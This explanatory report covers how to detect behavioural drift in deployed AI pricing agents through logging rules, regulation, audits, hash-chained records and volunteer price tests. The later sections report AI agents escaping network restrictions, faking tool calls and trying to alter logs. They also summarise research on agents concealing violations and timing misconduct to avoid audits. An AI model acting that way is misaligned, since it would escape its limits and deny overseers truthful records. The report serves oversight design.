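# Detecting behavioural drift in deployed AI agents: monitoring, audits and privacy

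## What does it mean for a deployed AI agent to drift?

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions, such as setting prices or placing bids, without a person approving each one. Firms already let such software make decisions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, as well as Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. A firm normally tests an agent before putting it to work. The agent then runs for months, and its behaviour can change during that time, sometimes without anyone at the firm deciding to change it.

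Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how a deployed agent acts, compared with a stated earlier period or specification. The baseline is the record of earlier or approved behaviour that an observer compares with later behaviour. The agent acts according to its policy, the written or learned rule that turns what it observes into an action. A policy can be one line of code ("charge two cents less than the cheapest rival"), a large table of learned values, or a language model together with its instructions and notes. The definition requires a lasting change because many agents act a little differently from one run to the next even without drift, and telling drift from this ordinary variation is a statistical problem.

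Evidence of drift comes from monitoring and audits. Monitoring is the ongoing measurement of a system in use. An audit is a bounded examination in which someone other than the system's operator checks the system or its records against a stated standard.

### A market to measure against

Pricing is a convenient place to study drift because economic theory supplies a scale for it. Much of the research uses the same simulated market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, chose for their experiments and later researchers took over. Two sellers offer similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. In every round both set a price at the same moment, and buyers choose between the first product, the second, and buying nothing. Demand has the "logit" form, in which the first seller's share of the buyers is

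share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

The 2 stands for the quality of the products and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 sets how different the products seem to buyers; a smaller number would make buyers quicker to switch. With 100 potential buyers, a seller's profit is (price − 1) × 100 × share.

The competitive price, also called the Nash price, is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. Any price above it is supra-competitive. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, calculates the competitive price for this market. A seller's best price is 1 + 0.25/(1 − share), which comes to about 1.47 when both sellers charge the same amount. A single owner of both products would charge more, because it keeps the sale when a buyer switches from one product to the other. Its best price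 for each product is 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2 × share), which gives a joint monopoly price of about 1.92.

Each seller would earn 33.7 a round if both charged 1.92, compared with 22.3 if both charged 1.47. But if one seller cut its price to 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.92, it would earn about 41 in that round and leave its rival with 20. Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message between them. In economic theory, the prospect of retaliation usually stops them from undercutting each other.

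Researchers disagree about how much of that theory belongs in the definition. Calvano and colleagues hold that high prices prove collusion only if a scheme of reward and punishment supports them. They point to an older experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which algorithms without memory, which could not punish a rival, restricted output even more than algorithms with memory. That result looks like a failure to learn. Sellers can also overcharge because they misread demand. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) covers firms that fit a wrong demand model and then choose the best price according to it. Fish and colleagues use a looser definition, which counts supra-competitive results from learning algorithms as algorithmic collusion whenever no human designed the algorithms to produce them. The choice of definition doesn't change what buyers pay, but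 it matters to a regulator who has to order a remedy, because retraining a bad forecaster is different from breaking up a pattern of retaliation.

The collusion index puts profits on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is joint monopoly:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If both sellers charge 1.70, each sells 43.5 units at a margin of 0.70 and earns 30.4. The index is then (30.4 − 22.3) ÷ (33.7 − 22.3), or about 0.71.

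| Price both charge | Units each sells | Profit each | Collusion index (profits) | Same formula on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 47.1 | 22.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 45.4 | 27.2 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 1.70 | 43.5 | 30.4 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1.80 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5 | 33.7 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is included because Garra applies the formula to prices and also calls the result a collusion index. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens near the monopoly price, so the profit version is well above the price version between those two prices. An index of 0.7 may therefore describe different markets in different studies. Both versions are negative when sellers price below the competitive level, and both require knowledge of costs and demand, which is available in a simulation but seldom in a real market.

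### Where the change comes from

Some agents keep learning after deployment. Calvano's team used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of every price in every situation and revises one entry after each round of sales. The agent mostly picks the price with the highest value, so any revision may change its policy. Such an agent is designed to drift, and the operator only hopes that it drifts in a good direction.

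Other agents learn nothing between releases, but their behaviour can change when their operator or supplier replaces the model inside them. Garra's experiment repeated the work of Fish and colleagues with the same market and instructions, but used DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of GPT-4. Under one of the two sets of instructions, the GPT-4 agents had settled above the competitive price, while the DeepSeek agents' prices were on average below it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested eight models in a version of the market with three sellers. In the runs it presents as representative, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the monopoly price within 20 rounds, while Llama-3.1 8B ended up selling below cost. None of these experiments swapped the model during a run, and a version upgrade is probably a smaller step than a change of supplier. Still, a firm that changes its model cannot be sure that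 its agent will set the same prices, even if the instructions stay the same.

An agent's memory can change its behaviour even if nobody changes the software. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so operators have it write notes for its own later use. In a pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues, agents wrote down "plans and insights" in each round and received them back in the next. The researchers then returned to an earlier point in finished runs, replaced the notes with text about avoiding price wars, and let the agents set prices again. Prices were substantially higher, although the model, instructions and market history were the same. An agent that has been writing its own notes for months may have written similar text by itself.

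Changes to an agent's tools, settings and instructions are easy to overlook because they seem routine. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problem to three unrelated product changes, none of which altered the underlying model. One, on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. Another, on April 16, added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. In its own account Anthropic wrote that the complaints were at first "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different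 time, so together they looked like a vague general decline. A log of model versions would not have recorded any of these changes, so a usable baseline has to include settings and instructions as well.

A few lines of instruction can change how an AI agent sets prices. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both ask for the highest long-run profit. They differ only at the end of the opening paragraph, where one repeats the emphasis on profit and the other mentions that a lower price sells more units. The first prompt led to consistently higher prices.

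An agent's environment can also change, and a pricing agent's environment consists largely of other agents. Calvano and colleagues explain that while a rival is learning or experimenting, the best policy for one's own agent keeps changing, and that no general theorem guarantees that two such learners will reach stable policies or that those policies will be sensible. One agent's drift can therefore set off another's, and an investigator who finds that both have changed may have trouble telling which changed first.

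### Changed inputs, changed behaviour, new harm

People use "drift" for three different events, and each can happen to a pricing agent without the other two. For example, an agent's policy might use two inputs, its own unit cost and one rival's last price. In the baseline period, the cost is 1 and both the agent and the rival charge 1.47.

Suppose first that the unit cost of both sellers rises to 1.20. The competitive price in this market is then about 1.65, and the agent, following the same policy as before, raises its price by 12 percent to that level. An alarm based only on price would go off, even though the agent would still charge the old price at the old cost. This change counts as drift if the baseline is the agent's average price, but not if the baseline is its price at a given cost. The second baseline is more useful for judging an agent, although it requires cost records that outsiders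 rarely have.

Now suppose the cost stays at 1 and the rival's price at 1.47, but the agent charges 1.40 after the operator installs an update. This is drift in the strict sense, because the agent's behaviour has changed even though its inputs have not. The seller loses about 2 percent of its profit and buyers pay less. A firm would want to know about the change, but a competition authority would have no reason to intervene.

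Harm can also appear when the agent's behaviour has not changed. Suppose a third seller enters the market, and the agent does not take its price as an input. Garra calculated that if the new seller sets prices at random close to 1.47, the competitive price for the two original sellers falls to about 1.39. (Lee and Park put it at about 1.37 if the third seller optimises like the others.) The agent still records a cost of 1 and a rival's price of 1.47, and it still charges 1.47, which is now above the competitive price. Buyers pay no more than they did before the third seller entered, but they pay more than they would under competition now, and nobody could detect this from the agent's own log of inputs and prices.

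*DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting drift caused by an agent's memory, makes the same distinction for agents that have nothing to do with prices. It scores "action drift" and "outcome drift" separately because a changed action may not affect the outcome. Action drift covers the agent's next step, meaning the tool it selects, the arguments it passes and the order of its calls. Outcome drift covers the consequences for security and for the task over the remaining steps.

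### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

The fullest official treatment of the subject is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It gives several reasons why tests before release fall short. Most of these tests take place in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. AI systems can respond differently to identical inputs, so passing a test does not guarantee how a system will behave later. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in ordinary use.

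Pricing agents are also hard to test because whether a price is competitive depends on rivals who are absent from the test. According to Calvano's team, whether learning agents settle on a stable and sensible policy can be verified only afterwards. Tests can also miss a change that has already happened, as when Anthropic's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems that Claude Code's users were reporting.

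NIST's definition of post-deployment monitoring is broad. It takes in any type of measurement, continuous or not, once a system is in at least partial working operation, provided that the measurement concerns the system and the parts it directly interacts with and not, say, the wider economy. For drift the continuing kind is what counts, because a single measurement has nothing to stand beside. The document sorts monitoring into six categories:

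- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its output good
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing"

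These categories came from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops drew 33 federal specialists, 26 from outside government and 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The result is a careful record of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not test any monitoring method. Participants were still asking how monitoring differs from an audit.

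Rao and colleagues say little about drift itself. They list its detection as a barrier under functionality, next to the cost of tracking a system over long periods and the shortage of verified correct answers to check outputs against. They also list a gap in establishing baselines and the thresholds at which a deviation should trigger a review. The choice of baseline matters because a monitor that compares each month only with the month before can miss a slow change. If an agent raises its price by one cent a month, the price goes from 1.47 to 1.70 in under two years, but the monitor never registers a change of more than a cent. A comparison with a fixed baseline would show the full 23-cent rise.

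Research on validating agents rarely focuses on change over time. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, sorted 262 papers on validating agents and related systems by their main concern. Behaviour was the main concern of 105, and only 14 focused on whether a system's validity lasts over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, so the exact counts deserve some caution, but the gap is wide.

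Treating drift as a question of functionality creates a further problem, at least for prices. The NIST passage describes drift as degradation, with models going stale. An agent that raises its price from 1.47 to 1.70 alongside its rival has not degraded by any measure its operator is likely to use. Its profit is up by 36 percent, so a functionality monitor would record an improvement. The change would count as a problem under compliance, which, together with operational monitoring, took up a smaller share of both the workshop statements and the literature.

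## What records can regulators require firms to keep and hand over?

An investigator who suspects drift usually arrives months after it began and has to rely on what the firm recorded at the time. Authorities in the EU and the US can demand almost any relevant record that a firm holds. Far fewer laws require a firm to create detailed records. Those laws cover particular uses of AI or particular markets, such as fuel, securities and energy, and don't apply to most pricing agents.

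### What a useful record contains

Seven pieces of information about each decision would support most of the tests an auditor might want to run. The examples below use the simulated market from the previous section, with a seller that charges 1.60 while its rival charges 1.47.

| Field | Example | What an investigator cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | June 3, 09:14:03 | Tell which seller moved first |
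| Model and configuration version | Model release, instructions, settings, tools, saved notes | Link a change to an update, or rerun the old agent |
| Inputs seen | Own cost 1.00, rival's price 1.47 | Separate a changed agent from a changed market |
| Action taken | Price of 1.60 | Establish that anything changed |
| Action probabilities | 1.47 with 90 percent, 1.60 with 10 percent | Notice a small change quickly |
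| Outcome | 34.7 units sold, profit 20.8 | Work out whether another price would have earned more |
| Human intervention | None | Attribute the price to the agent or to a person |

Timestamps have to be comparable across firms. If two sellers respond to each other within five minutes and one firm's clock runs ten minutes fast, a merged record can show the seller that acted first as the one that responded.

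Action probabilities, meaning how likely the agent is to take each available action, are the least familiar item. Suppose that in one situation an agent charges 1.60 10 percent of the time, and that after an update it does so 20 percent of the time. An investigator who has only the prices needs about 200 decisions from each period for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the agent logged its probabilities, one record from each period is enough. A Q-learning agent can log them easily because its exploration rule determines them. With a language model, the firm may have to estimate them by submitting the same input many times and counting the answers, which is possible only while the supplier still offers that version.

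Ordinary logs leave this field out. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current systems typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and that a log of system events does not show these. For example, if a manager overrides a pricing agent every Friday, an auditor with no record of the overrides could attribute the resulting weekly pattern to the software. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends logging users' changes and the output the operator expected.

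Records also become harder to use when several agents share a task, such as when one forecasts demand, another watches rivals and a third sets the price. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the planning behind a decision is then spread over several agents, so no single log contains all of it. Recording the same reference number for a decision in every agent's log would at least let an auditor link the entries.

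### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest logging duty for AI, but the duty applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance for individuals, but not pricing petrol, hotel rooms or ordinary goods. The Act doesn't define "agent", as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, so an agent's classification depends on its use. In their classification, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that runs advertising campaigns mainly has to meet transparency rules.

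For systems that do qualify, the official text of the Act's logging duty, the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and "substantial modification" of the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and allow the deployer (the organisation using the system) to monitor its operation. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Guidance for companies sometimes omits this limit. For example, BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide, presents roughly the same four items as the minimum for every high-risk system.

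An insurer's pricing agent therefore has to keep logs that serve certain purposes, but the Act does not tell the insurer to record action probabilities or the wording of a prompt. It arguably implies a record of versions, since a provider could hardly identify a substantial modification without one. Technical standards are supposed to specify the rest. Nannini and colleagues describe two drafts that deal with logging, and in April 2026 the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year. The researchers conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements, though this is a legal argument on which no authority has ruled. They also found that, as of early 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents or on behaviour that changes in use.

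The other duties determine who keeps the logs and who can see them.

| Article | Who must act | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system able to log events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Logs under its control, kept for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitoring in use, and logs under its control, kept for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | A monitoring plan, and data on performance over the system's lifetime |
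| 74 | Provider, at an authority's request | Documentation and training, validation and test data; source code under stricter conditions |

Six months of logs can miss most of a slow change. In the previous section's example, an agent raised its price by one cent a month, from 1.47 to 1.70, over 23 months. If the firm deletes logs after six months, an investigator who arrives at the end sees only the rise from 1.64 to 1.70. The records of the original price and the first 17 cents of the increase are gone. Six months is the minimum under Articles 19 and 26, which also require a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, so an authority could argue that a system prone to drift needs longer. However, data-protection law favours shorter retention.

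Article 72 comes closest to requiring providers to monitor for drift. They must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and assess whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse its interaction with other AI systems. Such analysis would be useful for two interacting pricing agents, but the Act does not cover them. Article 21 requires providers to give an authority access to the system's logs on a reasoned request. Under Article 74, an authority can get access to source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has already exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

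Firms do not yet have to keep logs under these rules. The high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, moves the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 are all postponed. Articles 72 and 74 are not, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are, so the monitoring duty has practically nothing to apply to until those dates. The amendment also dropped a planned binding template for monitoring plans and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

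A transitional rule matters more for drift than the delay. If a provider has lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, further units of that type can be sold without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, so a provider that replaces the model in its agent may well have to comply from then on. An agent whose behaviour shifts because of its accumulated notes or its rivals' conduct still has the same design, at least on a natural reading, and could keep operating without the required logs.

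The amendment also determines which authority investigates. The AI Office alone supervises most systems built by the same company that made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A retailer that builds an agent on another company's model remains under its national authority. A firm may decline a simple request for information from the AI Office, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the AI Office issues a formal decision, the firm must answer, and incomplete or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Officials can also enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal records. But these powers exist to enforce the AI Act, and a high price does not in itself violate the Act.

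### Platforms and competition authorities

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including the marketplaces of Amazon, Temu and Zalando. The Commission or the national coordinator can demand the data needed to check whether they comply with the Act, and can require them to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms.

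Outside researchers can also apply for access to a platform's data. A national coordinator checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need it for their project, and then directs the platform to provide access. The detailed procedure has been in force since October 29, 2025. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, a term that covers illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, including consumer protection. A study of coordinated prices might qualify under consumer protection, but this is uncertain. If a request would expose trade secrets or weaken the platform's security, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes.

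A marketplace receives every price that a seller's agent submits to it, so its records could show each price, when it was submitted and often the resulting sales for thousands of competing sellers, all timestamped by the same clock. Article 40 does not cover the sellers' own computers, which hold their costs, model versions and action probabilities.

Competition authorities can get information directly from sellers. Under Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural law on competition, the Commission can request information from firms, and they must answer if the request is a formal decision. The fine for incorrect information is up to 1 percent of turnover. The Commission can also open an inquiry into a whole sector, without suspecting a particular firm, when "rigidity of prices" or other circumstances suggest that competition isn't working. It can then question every firm in that sector.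 In the US, the Justice Department can issue a civil investigative demand before it brings a case. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports for a study. It did this in July 2024, when it asked eight companies, including Mastercard and the software firm PROS, about products that use personal data to set individual prices.

These powers extend to pricing agents of any kind, and cover their prices, costs and source code. But regulators can obtain only the records a firm still has when they ask, and competition law imposes no general duty to log an agent's decisions. American firms must preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect litigation, but an agent that overwrites its notes every round may have destroyed the relevant ones long before then.

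### Markets that report continuously

Some markets avoid this problem because firms must report continuously, even when no one suspects wrongdoing. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has run a transparency unit for fuel since 2013. Around 15,000 petrol stations must report every change in their prices for diesel and the two main grades of petrol within five minutes. The unit passes the data to consumer apps, and researchers also use it.

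The result is a long, complete and public series of timestamped actions. An investigator can set the baseline at any useful point, including years before a station adopted pricing software. But the feed contains nothing about the software, so outsiders have to infer from the prices when a station began using it. The feed also omits the station's costs, although wholesale fuel prices are a fair substitute.

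Financial regulators ask for more. Under MiFID II, the EU's securities law, a firm that uses high-frequency algorithms must store time-sequenced records of all its orders, including cancelled ones, and hand them over on request. It must keep them for five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum. Cancelled orders matter because a trading agent can influence a market by placing orders and cancelling them before they are filled. A regulator can also require the firm to describe its strategies and the limits it has set on its algorithms.

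Trade reports also identify the algorithm that made the decision. The firm must give each set of code or trading strategy its own identifier, use it consistently and never reassign it. This is the closest equivalent in current law to the version field in the table above. It works better for an algorithm that engineers rewrite from time to time than for one that keeps learning, because the learning algorithm's policy can change while its identifier stays the same. It is also unclear whether adding a few lines to a language model's instructions counts as creating a new strategy.

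Wholesale electricity and gas have similar rules. Under the EU regulation known as REMIT, traders report their transactions and orders to ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. Since an amendment in 2024, firms that trade by algorithm must also tell ACER and their national regulator, and the national regulator can ask how the strategies work. None of these feeds includes action probabilities or the inputs the agent used, although an investigator can often reconstruct the public inputs from the rest of the market's records.

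### RealPage and its monitor

A settlement can create duties that no general law imposes. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and so helped them align their rents. On November 24, 2025, the department filed a proposed settlement with a federal court in North Carolina. Such settlements are open to public comment for 60 days and bind the company only once a judge finds them in the public interest.

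The terms the Justice Department announced deal mostly with data. When the software calculates a rent, it may not use competitors' non-public information. RealPage may train its models on such information only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that held back rent reductions or aligned the prices of competing users, and it must stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys. A court-appointed monitor is to check that it complies.

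The monitor could check very little of this from rents alone. It needs dated training data to check the 12-month rule, the inputs to each recommendation to check the ban on competitors' current information, and the code and its settings to check the ban on certain features. Landlords can also reject recommendations, so the rents tenants paid may differ from those the software proposed. The monitor therefore needs nearly every field in the table for each version that RealPage releases.

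The settlement regulates what goes into the software, so it could miss drift in the recommendations that come out. A model trained entirely on old data could still start to recommend higher rents as conditions change, and the monitor could correctly report full compliance. Such conduct may or may not break the law.

### Auditors for six AI companies

The newest American commitments concern the companies that make the models. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI with the White House, and on December 3 they agreed on deadlines for implementing it. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety and engage an outside auditor to do the same by December 31, 2026. By the same date the companies are to announce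 a process for internal controls, partly to prevent models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

As reported, the commitments do not specify any access for the auditors, whether to logs, model versions or reasoning traces, or any right to question staff. They also do not require the auditors to publish anything. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Much will depend on each company's contract with its auditor. Even a generous contract would cover only the model maker's own records, whereas the retailer that uses a pricing agent holds the agent's inputs and the sales data.

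### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

A record is weak evidence if the agent it describes can edit it. An agent with permission to run commands on a company's server may also have permission to change the server's log of those commands. The firm may also have a motive to alter records before an inspection.

One safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and even a one-character change in the text produces a different code. In a chain, the code for each record also depends on the code before it:

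codeₙ = hash(recordₙ + codeₙ₋₁)

Suppose a log has 1,000 price decisions and somebody later changes the price in record 40 from 1.60 to 1.50. Code 40 no longer matches the record. If the editor recalculates it, code 41 no longer matches, and so on to the end. An editor with access to the whole log can recalculate all 961 codes from code 40 onwards, so that the whole chain matches again. The firm therefore has to deposit the latest code somewhere outside the editor's control, for example by sending it to a regulator or an auditor every night. The auditor later recomputes the chain and compares the result with the deposited code. The code by itself reveals practically nothing about the prices, so a firm can deposit it without disclosing its business.

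The other safeguard is to store the records themselves in a system where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. This also preserves the content, whereas a hash chain can prove that somebody destroyed a log but cannot restore it.

Neither method helps if the entry was false when it was written, so the system that carries out the action should write the record, not the agent that requested it. The marketplace that receives a price, or the bank that receives a payment order, also has its own record. Comparing that record with the firm's log can reveal both false and missing entries. For example, if the marketplace received 1,012 price changes and the firm's log has 1,000, twelve need explaining.

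AI agents have already tried to falsify records. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, according to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), and some agents tried to alter local logs, which were not the authoritative record. These agents were being tested on hacking, and no similar case involving pricing agents is publicly known. A Q-learning agent of the kind that Calvano's team studied can only choose prices, so it cannot edit a log, but a language model with access to a company's files might be able to.

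### More audits, better concealment

Reliable records would let an authority inspect a small random sample and rely on penalties to deter violations in the rest. Under a simple rule from the economics of enforcement, a potential offender complies when the probability of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from the offence, so a large penalty can make up for rare inspections. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, examine what happens to this rule when an agent can also spend effort hiding what it did.

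In their model an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and in the second case also chooses how much to conceal. Let g be its gain from the violation, k the cost of the concealment it chooses, p the probability of an audit, q the probability that an audit finds the evidence that is left, and S the penalty. In simplified form, the violation pays if

g − k − p × q × S > 0

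More concealment raises k, the concealment cost, and lowers q, the chance that an audit finds the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 100. For an agent that hides nothing, k is 0 and q is 100 percent. With careful concealment, k is 4 and q is 20 percent. Out of 100 agents, half would gain 5 from a violation and half would gain 10.

| Probability of an audit | Agents that would gain 5 | Agents that would gain 10 | Violations | Expected detections |
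|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | Violate openly | Violate openly | 100 | 4 |
| 10 percent | Comply | Violate and conceal | 50 | 1 |
| 31 percent | Comply | Comply | 0 | 0 |

In one example, raising the audit rate from 4 to 10 percent stops half of the violations. The rest become harder to find, and an agent that still violates has a 2 percent chance of being caught, down from 4. Detections therefore fall by three quarters, and an authority that counts them might think the problem nearly solved. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some misconduct but increases concealment among the agents that continue, so the rate at which auditors catch those agents can fall.

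Larger penalties help as long as some evidence survives. With a penalty of 1,000, an audit rate just above 3 percent is enough to deter everyone in the example. But if an agent can erase all the evidence at a cost of 8, an agent that would gain 10 from a violation still keeps 2, however large the penalty and however frequent the audits. The formal case for storing records outside the agent's reach is that it makes complete erasure either impossible or more costly than the violation is worth.

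The agent must also be unable to learn in advance whether it will be audited. If it can learn this by giving up 2 units of payoff, it can violate openly whenever no audit is coming and behave well otherwise. The penalty then has no effect, because the agent never incurs it, and the information remains worth getting until audits cover 80 percent of cases. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to this. Auditors can prevent it by choosing which cases to audit after the agent has acted.

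Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the Hugging Face incident. The evidence of the main violation survived the tampering attempts that investigators observed, but other conditions failed. On their message board, the agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had yet solved. Stopping earned nothing, and the worst penalty the agents expected was losing credit for the task, so trying something unauthorised was never worse than giving up. The scoring method was also fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to investigate it. Gans and Holden's remedies include giving an agent credit for stopping.

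Nordqvist (2026) stresses in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the results come from a theoretical model and do not measure how deployed agents behave. They also fit a developer better than a regulator. A developer sets the agent's training objective and can make the penalty in it as large as it likes, although the agent may not respond as the model assumes. A competition authority fines the firm, and both the law and the firm's wealth limit the fine. The finding about concealment probably applies to regulators too, since Gans and Holden cite earlier work on human offenders in which harsher enforcement led to more crime and fewer arrests.

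Even complete and truthful records are of little use if nobody can read them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident using about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). It delegated much of the reading to AI and spent roughly $400,000 on it (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). Price records are much quicker to process, because a computer can test a million rows in seconds, but somebody still has to examine the cases it flags. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) uses another theoretical model to show that a regulator that invests only partly in AI monitoring can end up with congestion instead of deterrence. When human reviewers are scarce, the share of false alarms matters as much as the number of violations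 detected.

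## What can auditors measure without the firm's cooperation?

Auditors can measure what a firm charges, and sometimes who pays more, without seeing its internal records. They can collect public prices, recruit volunteers to shop, set up test accounts, or ask customers and workers for copies of their own data. These methods don't reveal the software, so auditors have to infer a change in an agent's policy from the prices it sets.

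### Repeated collection of public prices

The simplest method is to list specific sellers and products, down to the package size, and have a program visit their pages on a fixed schedule. On each visit, the program saves the price, any crossed-out "original" price, whether the product is in stock, and the time. After a few months, the auditor has a price history that the firm can't edit or delete.

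This history can show that a posted price changed, by how much, and roughly when. If the program visits once an hour and two sellers both raise their prices between 9:00 and 10:00, the auditor can't tell which moved first. The history also leaves out sales and costs. The main source of error is that the program records only the price the site shows it, and other visitors may see a different price at the same moment.

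### Volunteers with the same shopping list

Volunteers who look up the same products at the same time can measure such differences. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, describes such a test on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform. The think tank ran it with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. Instacart had bought Eversight, whose AI software lets retailers run automated price experiments on shoppers, in 2022.

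The researchers ran five tests in September 2025, covering three Safeway stores and two Target stores. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, opened Instacart and chose the same store. They entered the same location or selected in-store pick-up so that their home addresses would not affect the price. Over about an hour, they added the same 18 to 20 products to their carts, then took screenshots without buying anything. For the fifth test, the volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington, D.C., and the results looked the same.

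The analysis includes 193 of the 437 people who took part. The researchers dropped the others because their files were incomplete or wrong. For example, some had picked an 18-ounce box of Cheerios instead of the 8.9-ounce one. Such mistakes are the main source of error in volunteer tests because they can look like price differences.

About 74 percent of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. At a Safeway in Seattle, a box of Wheat Thins crackers cost $3.99 for 8 percent of the shoppers, $4.31 for another 8 percent, $4.69 for 22 percent and $4.89 for 62 percent. The full basket there cost between $114.34 and $123.93. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly all shoppers fell into seven groups, and everyone within a group saw the same set of prices, a pattern that copying mistakes would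 be unlikely to produce.

If the software assigns prices at random, these percentages are also an outside estimate of the action probabilities that firms rarely log.

The researchers then checked whether age, race, gender, income or earlier use of Instacart explained who paid more. The differences were small and not statistically significant. With a sample of 193, they could still have missed a small effect. If basket totals typically differ from the average by 2.5 percent, comparing two groups of about 96 people would probably detect a 1 percent gap but would usually miss a 0.5 percent gap. The researchers also didn't collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests.

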